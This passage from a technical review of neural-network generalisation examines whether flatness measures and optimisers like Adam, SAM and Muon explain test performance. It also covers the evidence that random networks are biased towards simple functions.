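The reply is weaker for other optimisers. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, so in the simplest case it moves a and b by equal amounts and preserves a − b instead of a² − b². If both methods start at (1.5, 0.1) and take small steps until ab = 1, gradient descent ends with a top curvature of 3.00 and the idealised Adam with 3.96. Both solutions compute the same function, so ordinary training can produce a difference in sharpness without a difference in function. A difference of a third is small compared with those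 that Dinh and colleagues constructed, but a real network has many thousands of such pairs of weights, and the optimiser affects all of them. The problem matters less when comparing runs of a single optimiser, which should all have about the same bias.

### Adaptive sharpness and what it leaves out

Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. It is

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

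If the perturbation in the two-weight example is δ = (au, bv), with u² + v² ≤ ρ², then the loss on the curve ab = 1 rises by about ½(u + v)², which does not depend on a or b. The largest possible rise is therefore about ρ² everywhere on the curve, including at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Adaptive sharpness does not correct for all the symmetries of transformers. Attention layers use some pairs of weight matrices, G and K, only through the product GKᵀ, which stays the same if GA⁻¹ replaces G and KAᵀ replaces K, for any invertible matrix A. Adaptive sharpness corrects for matrices A that rescale individual columns, but not for those that mix columns. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculated that these symmetries account for 2d² dimensions in a simple attention layer with 4d² weights, so half of the dimensions are redundant.

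Da Silva and colleagues propose an alternative, geodesic sharpness, which treats all weights related by a symmetry as a single point and measures perturbations along the shortest paths in the resulting space. Adaptive sharpness is a first-order approximation to it. They report stronger correlations with generalisation than they had seen from any earlier measure, on both vision transformers and language models. Removing the symmetries does not determine how to measure distance, and they tested two of the possible ways.

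Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident the model is. If a linear classifier already gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights drives its adaptive sharpness towards zero, as *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) points out.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argued that what matters is how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. They divide each curvature λᵢ by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, and define sharpness as the negative of the Rényi entropy of these shares,

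−[1/(1 − α)] log Σ pᵢ^α,

where α is a positive number other than 1. Larger values of α give more weight to the largest curvatures. With four directions, curvatures of (1, 1, 1, 1) give −1.39, the flattest possible value, and (4, 0, 0, 0) gives 0, the sharpest.

Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant multiplies all its curvatures by a common factor, which cancels in the shares, so rescaling a whole layer does not change the measure for that layer. Rescaling individual units does change it, because some of the layer's curvatures then change more than others. Because the measure ignores overall scale, curvatures of (100, 100, 100, 100) also give −1.39, and a valley 100 times steeper in every direction counts as equally flat. The measure therefore does not capture the original idea that the loss should rise slowly around a good solution.

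Zhang, Sun and Liu compared the measure with several others on residual networks and a small vision transformer, and reported that it correlated best with the generalisation gap. They chose the α that gave the highest correlation in each case, which makes the measure look better, although they also searched over 13 perturbation sizes for the sharpness-based measures. A rule based on the shape of the Hessian spectrum did predict whether α should be above or below 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. But their networks differed in optimiser, learning rate and weight decay at once, so a high correlation across them does not show that the measure can explain differences between optimisers.

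### How Adam, SAM and Muon update the weights

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then moves the weight by −ηm/√v, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A weight with consistently tiny gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. Because Adam in effect rescales each direction before stepping, its stability depends on the curvature after rescaling, which Čović and colleagues call effective sharpness. Adam can therefore settle where the raw curvature is too high for gradient descent at the same learning rate.

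SAM aims to minimise the loss and its sharpness together, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) describes. Each update has two steps. SAM first moves uphill by a fixed distance ρ,

ε = ρ g/‖g‖,

and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

For small ρ, the gradient at the uphill point is about g + ρHg/‖g‖. The second term is ρ times the gradient of ‖g‖, so SAM behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on its slope. In a steep-sided valley the slope is large even close to the bottom, so the penalty pushes the weights towards wider valleys. SAM needs a second gradient computation at every step.

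Muon, which dates from 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a long list. It accumulates gradients in a momentum matrix M, which has a singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal entries of Σ give the strength of M in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon replaces all these strengths with approximately 1 and updates the weights by

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Muon* that Muon approximates UVᵀ by applying a short polynomial in M five times, which needs only matrix multiplications and takes much less computation than an exact decomposition.

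A 2 × 2 example shows how the updates differ. Let M have rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. SGD with momentum takes a step proportional to M, almost all of it in the stronger direction. If Adam's running averages match the current gradient, it moves all four weights equally, and its step, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), has no component in the weaker direction. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and goes equally far in both directions.

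### What SAM gains, and whether flatness is the reason

SAM is the closest thing to a direct intervention on sharpness, and it does improve accuracy. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give these test accuracies:

| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.18% | 96.74% | 79.89% | 81.08% |
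| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.93% | 97.52% | 82.56% | 84.71% |
| PyramidNet-110 | 97.10% | 97.65% | 83.38% | 86.06% |

SAM's gains are about half a point on CIFAR-10 and one to three points on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it also lowered the top curvature from 290.51 to 166.59.

Deng and Pang also studied how the radius ρ affects sharpness. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that SAM is stable at a minimum only if

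λ₁ ≤ [bΓ/(2ρη²)]^(1/3),

where b is the batch size and Γ limits the size of the gradient. They then trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. A larger radius went with lower top curvature in all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, and the relation was statistically significant in 49.

Deng and Pang compared peak test accuracy across all these settings with [b/(2ρη²)]^(1/3), the part of the bound determined by batch size b, radius ρ and learning rate η. Accuracy rose with this number, with rank correlations of 0.905 and 0.907 for the two architectures. If flatter solutions generalised better, accuracy should have fallen, because a higher number loosens the bound. However, the number does not measure sharpness, and its lowest values combine small batches with high learning rates and large radii,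 which may simply make training unstable. Even so, Deng and Pang's evidence that SAM lowers sharpness is much clearer than their evidence that lower sharpness raises accuracy.

Results from variants of SAM support the same conclusion. Eigen-SAM targets the top curvature more directly, but on CIFAR-100 Zhang, Sun and Liu found it slightly behind plain SAM on two networks and 0.7 points behind on a third. Adaptive SAM, which scales its perturbations to the size of the weights, beat plain SAM by 0.34 points on a 56-layer residual network, where plain SAM had beaten SGD by 2.26. It was 1.9 points better than plain SAM on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, but 0.6 points worse when they fine-tuned a vision transformer. Correcting for the size of the weights sometimes helps, but plain SAM already had most of the advantage over SGD.

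Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found cases in which sharpness cannot fully explain generalisation. They studied two-layer ReLU networks and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. The inputs were lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two.

Wen and colleagues proved that, without bias terms in the first layer, all the flattest interpolating solutions generalise well, given enough training data. With bias terms, this no longer holds. A hidden unit can then respond to exactly one training input and ignore all others, because the inputs are corners of a cube and a plane can cut off any single corner. A network with one such unit per training example memorises the training set and outputs zero for everything else. They proved that no interpolating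 solution is flatter than this one, although another equally flat solution makes no errors. SAM failed to generalise in this case.

In a third architecture, which uses a simplified form of layer normalisation that rescales the hidden signals for each input, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, but SAM found one that generalised well. Since both kinds are as flat as possible, flatness cannot explain why SAM reached the better one. Something else about SAM's path through the loss landscape must explain it, and Wen and colleagues did not identify what. The result shows that when a sharpness-reducing method improves generalisation, the lower sharpness is not necessarily the cause. Because the task is artificial and the networks are small, it does not show how much of SAM's benefit on photographs has another source.

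### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that sharpness and generalisation can move in opposite directions on ordinary image tasks. They trained residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, and matched random seeds across comparisons. Two of their three sharpness measures do not change when whole layers are rescaled, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply in its simplest form.

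The regularised networks were often sharper than the plain ones, but generalised better. They also tended to have better-calibrated confidence, cope better with corrupted images and agree more with each other across runs. Networks trained with SAM showed the same pattern, and their greater sharpness seems to conflict with the drop in top curvature that Deng and Pang measured. The two results come from different measures, and SAM controls the rise in loss only within a small radius of the current weights.

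Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. In a simple two-class problem, they moved the classes closer together so that the networks needed a tighter boundary between them. Sharpness rose, even though the networks still generalised perfectly. By this account, a solution may be sharp because the task requires precision, or flat because the network has learned something cruder.

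Confidence could explain part of the result more simply. Augmentation and weight decay tend to stop a network from becoming extremely confident on its training images, and with cross-entropy a less confident network has higher curvature. None of the three measures removes this effect. The extra sharpness would then be a side effect of regularisation rather than a sign of a richer function. Under either explanation, picking the flatter network would be a mistake.

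The relation also depended on how the networks were trained. Flatness correlated strongly with a small generalisation gap among unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Čović and colleagues found much the same when they compared optimisers.

### The Muon experiments

Čović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon, one with ordinary weight decay and one that rescales each weight matrix to a standard size before every update. The learning rate was either fixed or decayed linearly to the end of training. For each combination of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, they ran an automated search of 128 to 512 trials to find the settings with the best validation accuracy, then trained 64 networks with those settings for 16 epochs. Because the 64 runs share their settings, they should differ only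 in random factors such as the starting weights. This removes the confounding between sharpness and learning rate that affects most earlier experiments.

At a fixed learning rate, sharper runs had larger generalisation gaps. The correlation between raw sharpness and the gap ranged from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD, and with adaptive sharpness it ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. These correlations are some of the better evidence for the flat minima hypothesis, because neither the architecture nor the training settings can account for them. Squaring the correlations shows that adaptive sharpness accounts for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap among runs of one optimiser.

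The correlation disappeared under the decaying schedule. One likely reason is that the gap hardly varied between runs. Its standard deviation was at most 0.003 for every optimiser, compared with 0.007 to 0.051 at a fixed rate. The fixed-rate correlation may also be partly a result of unfinished training. If a network is still taking large steps when training stops, its sharpness and its gap could both depend on whether it happened to stop at a good or a bad moment.

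The averages show what happens between optimisers.

| Learning rate | Optimiser | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap | Raw sharpness (hundreds) | Adaptive sharpness (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon, normalised | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | Muon, weight decay | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Fixed | SGD | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 2.06 |
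| Fixed | Adam | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 1.93 |
| Decaying | Muon, normalised | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Decaying | Muon, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Decaying | SGD | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Decaying | Adam | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

At a fixed learning rate, Adam has the highest raw sharpness but the smallest generalisation gap. SGD's adaptive sharpness is two and a half times that of normalised Muon, but their gaps are the same. Under the decaying schedule, Adam's raw sharpness is 35 times SGD's, but their gaps differ by only 0.01 and their validation accuracies are equal.

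Muon's rank on the adaptive measure also reverses, from the flattest of the three optimisers at a fixed learning rate to the sharpest under the decaying schedule. Muon changes little, with the normalised version going from 0.82 to 0.71, but decay makes the other two much flatter. SGD falls from 2.06 to 0.32 and Adam from 1.93 to 0.56. Which optimiser finds flatter solutions therefore depends on how the learning rate changes during training.

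### Muon and the stability limit

Part of the reason may be that the stability limit that ties sharpness to the learning rate η in gradient descent does not hold for Muon. In a separate experiment, Čović and colleagues trained a fully connected network with full batches on a small subset of CIFAR-10. Adam's effective sharpness stayed near the expected limit, and that of RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam, stayed slightly above it. Muon's rose well above its limit of 3.8/η, but training did not diverge. After the loss had converged, Muon's raw sharpness fell quickly, while Adam's and RMSprop's levelled off.

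They suggest, but did not test, that Muon's steps line up poorly with the directions of highest effective curvature. The length of the steps may also matter. It stays about the same however large the gradient is, so Muon's errors cannot multiply as they do in gradient descent above the limit. If the limit does not constrain Muon, there is little reason to expect a lower learning rate to let its sharpness rise as it does for gradient descent.

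### Language models

Muon is mainly used to train language models, where the evidence about flatness is more limited. *MONA* (2026) compares Muon with a version that adds an acceleration term, using both to pretrain a language model with about six billion weights, only a fraction of which are active for any one input. Sharpness is measured as the rise in loss after moving the weights a distance of 0.001 along the gradient. Both runs started at 0.000517. After 500 training steps, sharpness was 0.000629 for MONA and 0.000719 for Muon, and for the rest of training MONA's was similar or slightly lower. On a smaller model, MONA also reached a lower validation loss than Muon, which did better than AdamW, a common form of Adam.

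This fits the flat minima hypothesis but hardly tests it. For a move this short, the rise in loss is about 0.001 times the length of the gradient, plus half a millionth of the curvature. Curvature would have to be around 1,000 to contribute 0.0005, so the measure probably reflects mostly the gradient. Pretraining also tends to use each text only about once, so the loss on training text is close to the loss on new text, which leaves little generalisation gap for flatness to explain. An optimiser that does better in this setting has mostly lowered the loss faster.

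Zhai and colleagues added SAM's uphill step to Muon and report better results on three image datasets and on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. Their best variant steps uphill along Muon's accumulated momentum instead of the current gradient, which avoids SAM's second gradient computation. Adding SAM's step can evidently improve on Muon alone. But the improvement again comes from a sharpness-reducing method, and Wen and colleagues showed that such methods can help for reasons other than lower sharpness.

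### Within one optimiser and between optimisers

Flatness best explains differences in generalisation between runs of the same optimiser when training ends at a high learning rate. It explains differences between optimisers less well. Zhang, Reid and colleagues likewise found that flatness can stop correlating with generalisation when networks are trained with Adam or Entropy-SGD, a method that favours wide valleys.

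On a plot of adaptive sharpness against the generalisation gap, each optimiser's runs form a separate cluster. Čović and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which they think is still affected by parametrisation. A better measure might bring the clusters together. This is plausible because adaptive sharpness does not account for some symmetries. However, the hypothesis cannot be falsified if every failure is attributed to the measure. A fair test would settle on a measure before applying it to optimisers that were not used to choose it.

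Even a perfect sharpness measure would have little to explain in these experiments. Under the decaying schedule, normalised Muon is 2 points more accurate than SGD on both the training and validation data, and the gap between training and validation accuracy is 0.06 for both optimisers. Muon's advantage here comes from fitting the training set better, whereas the flat minima hypothesis tries to explain differences in the gap.

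## Sampling networks at random to see which functions are common

Sharpness explains little of the difference between optimisers, and most optimisers find networks that generalise fairly well. The volume hypothesis attributes the good generalisation to the architecture, which makes some functions far more common than others before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appeared.

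### Counting functions on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination, fully describes the function the network computes. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ settings of the weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, recorded the string for each setting, and counted how often each string appeared.

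If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one repeat in 10¹⁰ draws would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. In fact some functions came up again and again, and their frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could reveal. The choice of weight distribution made very little difference. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

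P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(88.7r),

a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable parameters. By this formula, the most common function turns up in about 1.1% of draws, which is about 4 × 10³⁶ times as often as it would if all functions were equally likely.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, but this assumes the formula holds down to the rarest function. The formula also implies that about four in five of the 10¹⁰ draws gave functions with probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, which are too small for the experiment to measure.

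### Why common functions are simple

The standard theoretical measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's string of labels. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it with a score based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which cuts a string into words that have not appeared earlier in it. The score is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. A string of alternating zeros and ones has three words in either direction and scores 21, while a constant string scores 7 by definition.

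All the common functions had low scores. The score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which has nothing to do with the function itself. But the same pattern appeared with other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression that computes the function.

A short argument from coding theory explains why a common function cannot be very complex. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can in principle work out P(f) for every function, then give short codewords to common functions and long ones to rare functions. A good code of this kind uses about −log₂ P(f) bits for f, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws needs about 10 bits. A program that prints f then needs only this codeword and a description of the network, M, so

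K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(M) + constant,

which rearranges to

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(M) + constant).

In practice, Valle Pérez and colleagues replace K(f) with the Lempel–Ziv score multiplied by a constant a, and the other terms with a constant b. Both constants depend on the network but not on f.

The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but simple functions can still be rare. It holds even if all functions are equally common, so only an experiment can show that a network is biased. The bound is informative only if the network has a much shorter description than a typical function. This is true when there are many inputs, because a typical function of n input bits takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe, while the network's description grows only with the logarithm of n. With seven inputs, a typical function takes 128 bits, and a program that builds and runs a network would probably be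 longer. For this network, the argument therefore gives a reason to expect the pattern, but the evidence for it comes from the count.

### Estimating P(f) for images

Counting does not work for a realistic set of images, because the chance that random weights label 10,000 training images correctly is far too small to measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the fact that an infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process. Each output is a sum of contributions from a great many independent hidden units, so by the central limit theorem it has a normal distribution. The outputs y for any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution with density proportional to

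exp(−½ yᵀC⁻¹y),

where the covariance matrix C depends on the inputs, the architecture and the variances of the weights and biases. The label is 1 if the output is positive and 0 if it is not. The probability of a set of labels is therefore the probability that every output has the right sign.

For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the probability that both labels are 1 is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π. This is 25% when the outputs are uncorrelated and 43% when ρ = 0.9, so random networks tend to give similar inputs the same label. Over thousands of inputs, this mild tendency makes some labellings very much more probable than others.

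There is no such simple formula for many inputs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated the probabilities with expectation propagation. For ten MNIST digits, they could check their estimates against 10⁷ random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units. The Gaussian process matched the networks very closely, although expectation propagation seemed to put the probabilities somewhat too high. For 1,000 inputs, they could only compare expectation propagation with a second approximation, and the two log-probabilities differed by less than about 10%. A 10% error in a log-probability of −300 changes the probability by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³, so the method can detect differences of hundreds of orders of magnitude but is unreliable for small ones.

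They also applied it to the labels that random convolutional networks gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings had a lower critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label flips after some small change to the pixels. This extends the link between probability and simplicity to images, though with a different measure of complexity.

Most importantly, the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning. When a finite network trains, its hidden layers learn to respond to patterns that are useful for the task. In the infinite limit used here, the hidden layers keep the features they had at the start, and training changes only how the output combines them. The results also depend on the assumed variance of the weights. On the seven-bit problem, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the Gaussian process agreed well with trained networks when the weights had a standard deviation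 of 10, but much less well when the standard deviation was 1.

### How often SGD finds each function

P(f) can explain how trained networks behave only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to it. Mingard and colleagues tested this by estimating two probabilities for functions that fit a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f. The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), is the probability that guess and check would return f.

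In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images from different random starting weights, stopped each run after the first epoch that ended with every training image classified correctly, and recorded the network's labels for 100 test images. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million sets of test labels from the Gaussian process given the same training data. They used squared error because the posterior then has an exact formula, whereas with cross-entropy they had to approximate it with expectation propagation.

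There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and only about one in 10²⁵ of them has three or fewer mistakes. Yet the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and Gaussian process sampling. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

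The agreement is less informative than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent under both methods, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. If both methods misclassify the same few images at similar rates, the same functions will therefore be likely under both.

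Not every accurate method matches SGD as closely as the Gaussian process does. The neural tangent kernel describes an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between the Gaussian process at 1.61% and SGD at 1.88%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. The closer match between SGD and the Gaussian process is therefore evidence that function volume influences training.

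Mingard and colleagues explain the match with a heuristic argument. If one function fills a vastly larger part of weight space than another, more starting points will probably lead to it, even if the optimiser is itself biased towards some functions. The argument fails if the volumes are too similar, as one of their experiments illustrates.

| Task | Optimiser | Average error, trained networks | Average error, Gaussian process |
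|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| MNIST | Adagrad, with 64 extra epochs | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Ionosphere (radar data, 301 training examples) | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomised | SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% |

With a fifth of the labels randomised, the trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias in the posterior, which allows other influences to determine where training ends. This fits their argument, but it limits the claim that volume determines the broad outcome of training. The difference in error, 7.6 percentage points, is larger than any large-batch penalty that Keskar and colleagues measured, and in this case the optimiser's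 influence made generalisation worse.

### Differences between optimisers and settings

The same method can show how changing the training settings affects individual functions. With Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.20% to 2.67%. Multiplying the learning rate by four at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then appeared about as often as they had at batch size 128. The trade-off between learning rate and batch size therefore seems to apply to particular functions as well as to average accuracy.

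With squared error, however, larger batches generalised better. This counts against the theory that small batches help because their noise drives training towards flat minima, unless the noise acts differently under the two losses.

The choice of optimiser also affected how often training found each function. The frequencies were similar for Adam and Adagrad, and for RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128, so some of the difference between optimisers may be the same kind of effect as changing the batch size.

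Mingard and colleagues call all these effects second-order. The effects are tiny on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but the error still more than doubled between batch sizes of 32 and 512. The task is also so easy that the optimiser can make little difference in percentage points. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may matter more on tasks with higher error.

### Weakening the bias

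If networks generalise because they are biased towards simple functions, weakening this bias should make them generalise worse. The original experiment could not test this because the bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the initial weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Large initial weights put these networks in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs often get unrelated labels.

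The network had ten layers of 40 units and again took seven binary inputs. The researchers varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the random initial weights, from 1 to 8. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, using a version of SGD that concentrates on examples the network gets wrong, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with σ_w = 8 did much worse than networks with σ_w = 1. When the target was very complex, both did badly. For comparison, a learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

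The network with σ_w = 8 still has a strong preference for simple functions. Its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This is not enough, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

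When α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When α = 0.8, a function of complexity 120 is 2⁸⁰ times less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many of them, so complexity 120 is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely overall as complexity 20. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat for σ_w = 1 and weighted heavily towards complex functions for σ_w = 8.

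They also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for an error rate of 10% and 64 examples. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied it by P(K). Their predictions matched the trained networks well at both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. The predictions used no information about SGD, so on this problem the architecture and the initial weights account for most of what training finds.

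Larger initial weights also gave higher test error after training on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, the difference shrank when the researchers randomised a quarter or half of the labels, which made the target more complex.

Large initial weights could also harm training in ways unrelated to simplicity. The *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper reports a check on ReLU networks, whose bias towards simplicity barely changes as σ_w rises. They generalised worse at higher σ_w when trained with squared error, so large initial weights can do harm without weakening the bias. With cross-entropy, which the main experiments used, the networks kept generalising well, as the simplicity explanation predicts.

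The researchers could not make the bias towards simplicity much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1. Their results therefore show that a weaker bias is worse on simple targets, but not whether the usual strength is best.

### Small networks and infinitely wide ones

One referee objected that nobody uses ten layers of 40 units on seven-bit inputs, and that such an unrealistic network cannot support general conclusions. The authors replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet. Their network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, so it also raises the question of why networks generalise. They also added an experiment with 128 binary inputs. An ordinary network again generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger initial weights did not generalise at all.

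Another referee thought the infinitely wide case was already fairly well understood. An infinitely wide network is equivalent to a kernel method, an older kind of model that fits data with a weighted combination of fixed functions. These methods generalise well when a few of their most heavily weighted functions are enough to describe the target. The authors answered that one can calculate the error with this theory, but that it does not explain why real targets match the kernel so well.

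These are reasonable replies if the question is why networks generalise at all. They are less convincing for large modern networks, because the seven-bit task allows little feature learning and the infinite limit excludes it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues expect feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

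### Whether simplicity is an explanation

All learning methods do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so a preference for simple functions helps only when the targets are simple. There is some evidence that common image datasets are simple. For example, Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that much of the explanation depends on assuming that the data are simple, and that the name "Occam's razor" hides this. The classical guarantees hold whether or not the world is simple, but they require a class of models with limited flexibility, and a class of simple models can still be flexible. For example, the curves y = sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but they can fit arbitrarily large datasets with any labels.

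Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption but endorse none. One is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A more modest option is to defend the assumption separately for each kind of task.

Their objection is sound, but the evidence for the volume hypothesis depends on whether random networks are likely to produce the labels of real data, and researchers can estimate this without measuring complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate the probability of the training labels, and found that it fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more of the labels. So there is good evidence that networks and image data match, but why they match is still unexplained, and calling both of them simple does not explain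 it.

Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s may offer a deeper explanation. It uses a universal prior, which gives a hypothesis of complexity K a probability of roughly 2^(−K). This has the same form as the bias of a network with α = 1. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, left open whether the connection was "superficial or profound". The published version only calls it an interesting direction to explore.

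The connection may not be deep, for two reasons. First, changing the programming language can shift Kolmogorov complexity by up to a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very long strings but could reverse the ranking of functions on 128 inputs. Second, the universal prior favours anything a short program can print, including a long run of the digits of π or the output of a pseudorandom number generator. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that networks cannot predict a good pseudorandom generator, and found no function that was both common and complex by the Lempel–Ziv score. Networks therefore seem to favour a narrower kind of regularity than the universal prior does, and results proved for that prior need not apply to them.

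## Sharpness and function volume tested on the same networks

The experiments described so far measured either sharpness or function volume, but not both on the same networks. Zhang, Reid and colleagues measured both and asked which was more closely related to test accuracy. Their networks and datasets were small even for 2021, but the design is still useful because it compares the two explanations directly.

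### Making networks generalise badly

Testing a measure of generalisation requires networks that fit the same training data but differ widely on new data. Ordinary training rarely produces the bad ones. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, made them by adding an attack set, a collection of extra images that all have wrong labels. They minimised

L_train(w) + κ L_attack(w),

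where κ sets how much the attack set counts. A network with enough weights can fit both sets. It still classifies the original training images correctly, but fitting the wrong labels spoils its answers on new images. Changing κ or the size of the attack set controls the damage.

Wu and colleagues used this method to compare curvatures in a convolutional network with 3,781 weights, trained on 512 MNIST images. The bad solutions had much larger top eigenvalues than the good ones, but a measure built from these eigenvalues could hardly separate solutions that generalised about equally well. On three MNIST networks trained without an attack set, SGD was at most about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than full-batch gradient descent. They concluded that the choice of optimiser cannot explain the difference between a good network and one that does no better than chance.

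Zhang, Reid and colleagues mixed the attack set into the training data, varying its size from zero to that of the training set. They turned MNIST into a two-class task, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 500 correctly labelled training images and 1,000 test images. They used only the cars and cats from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units on both tasks, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

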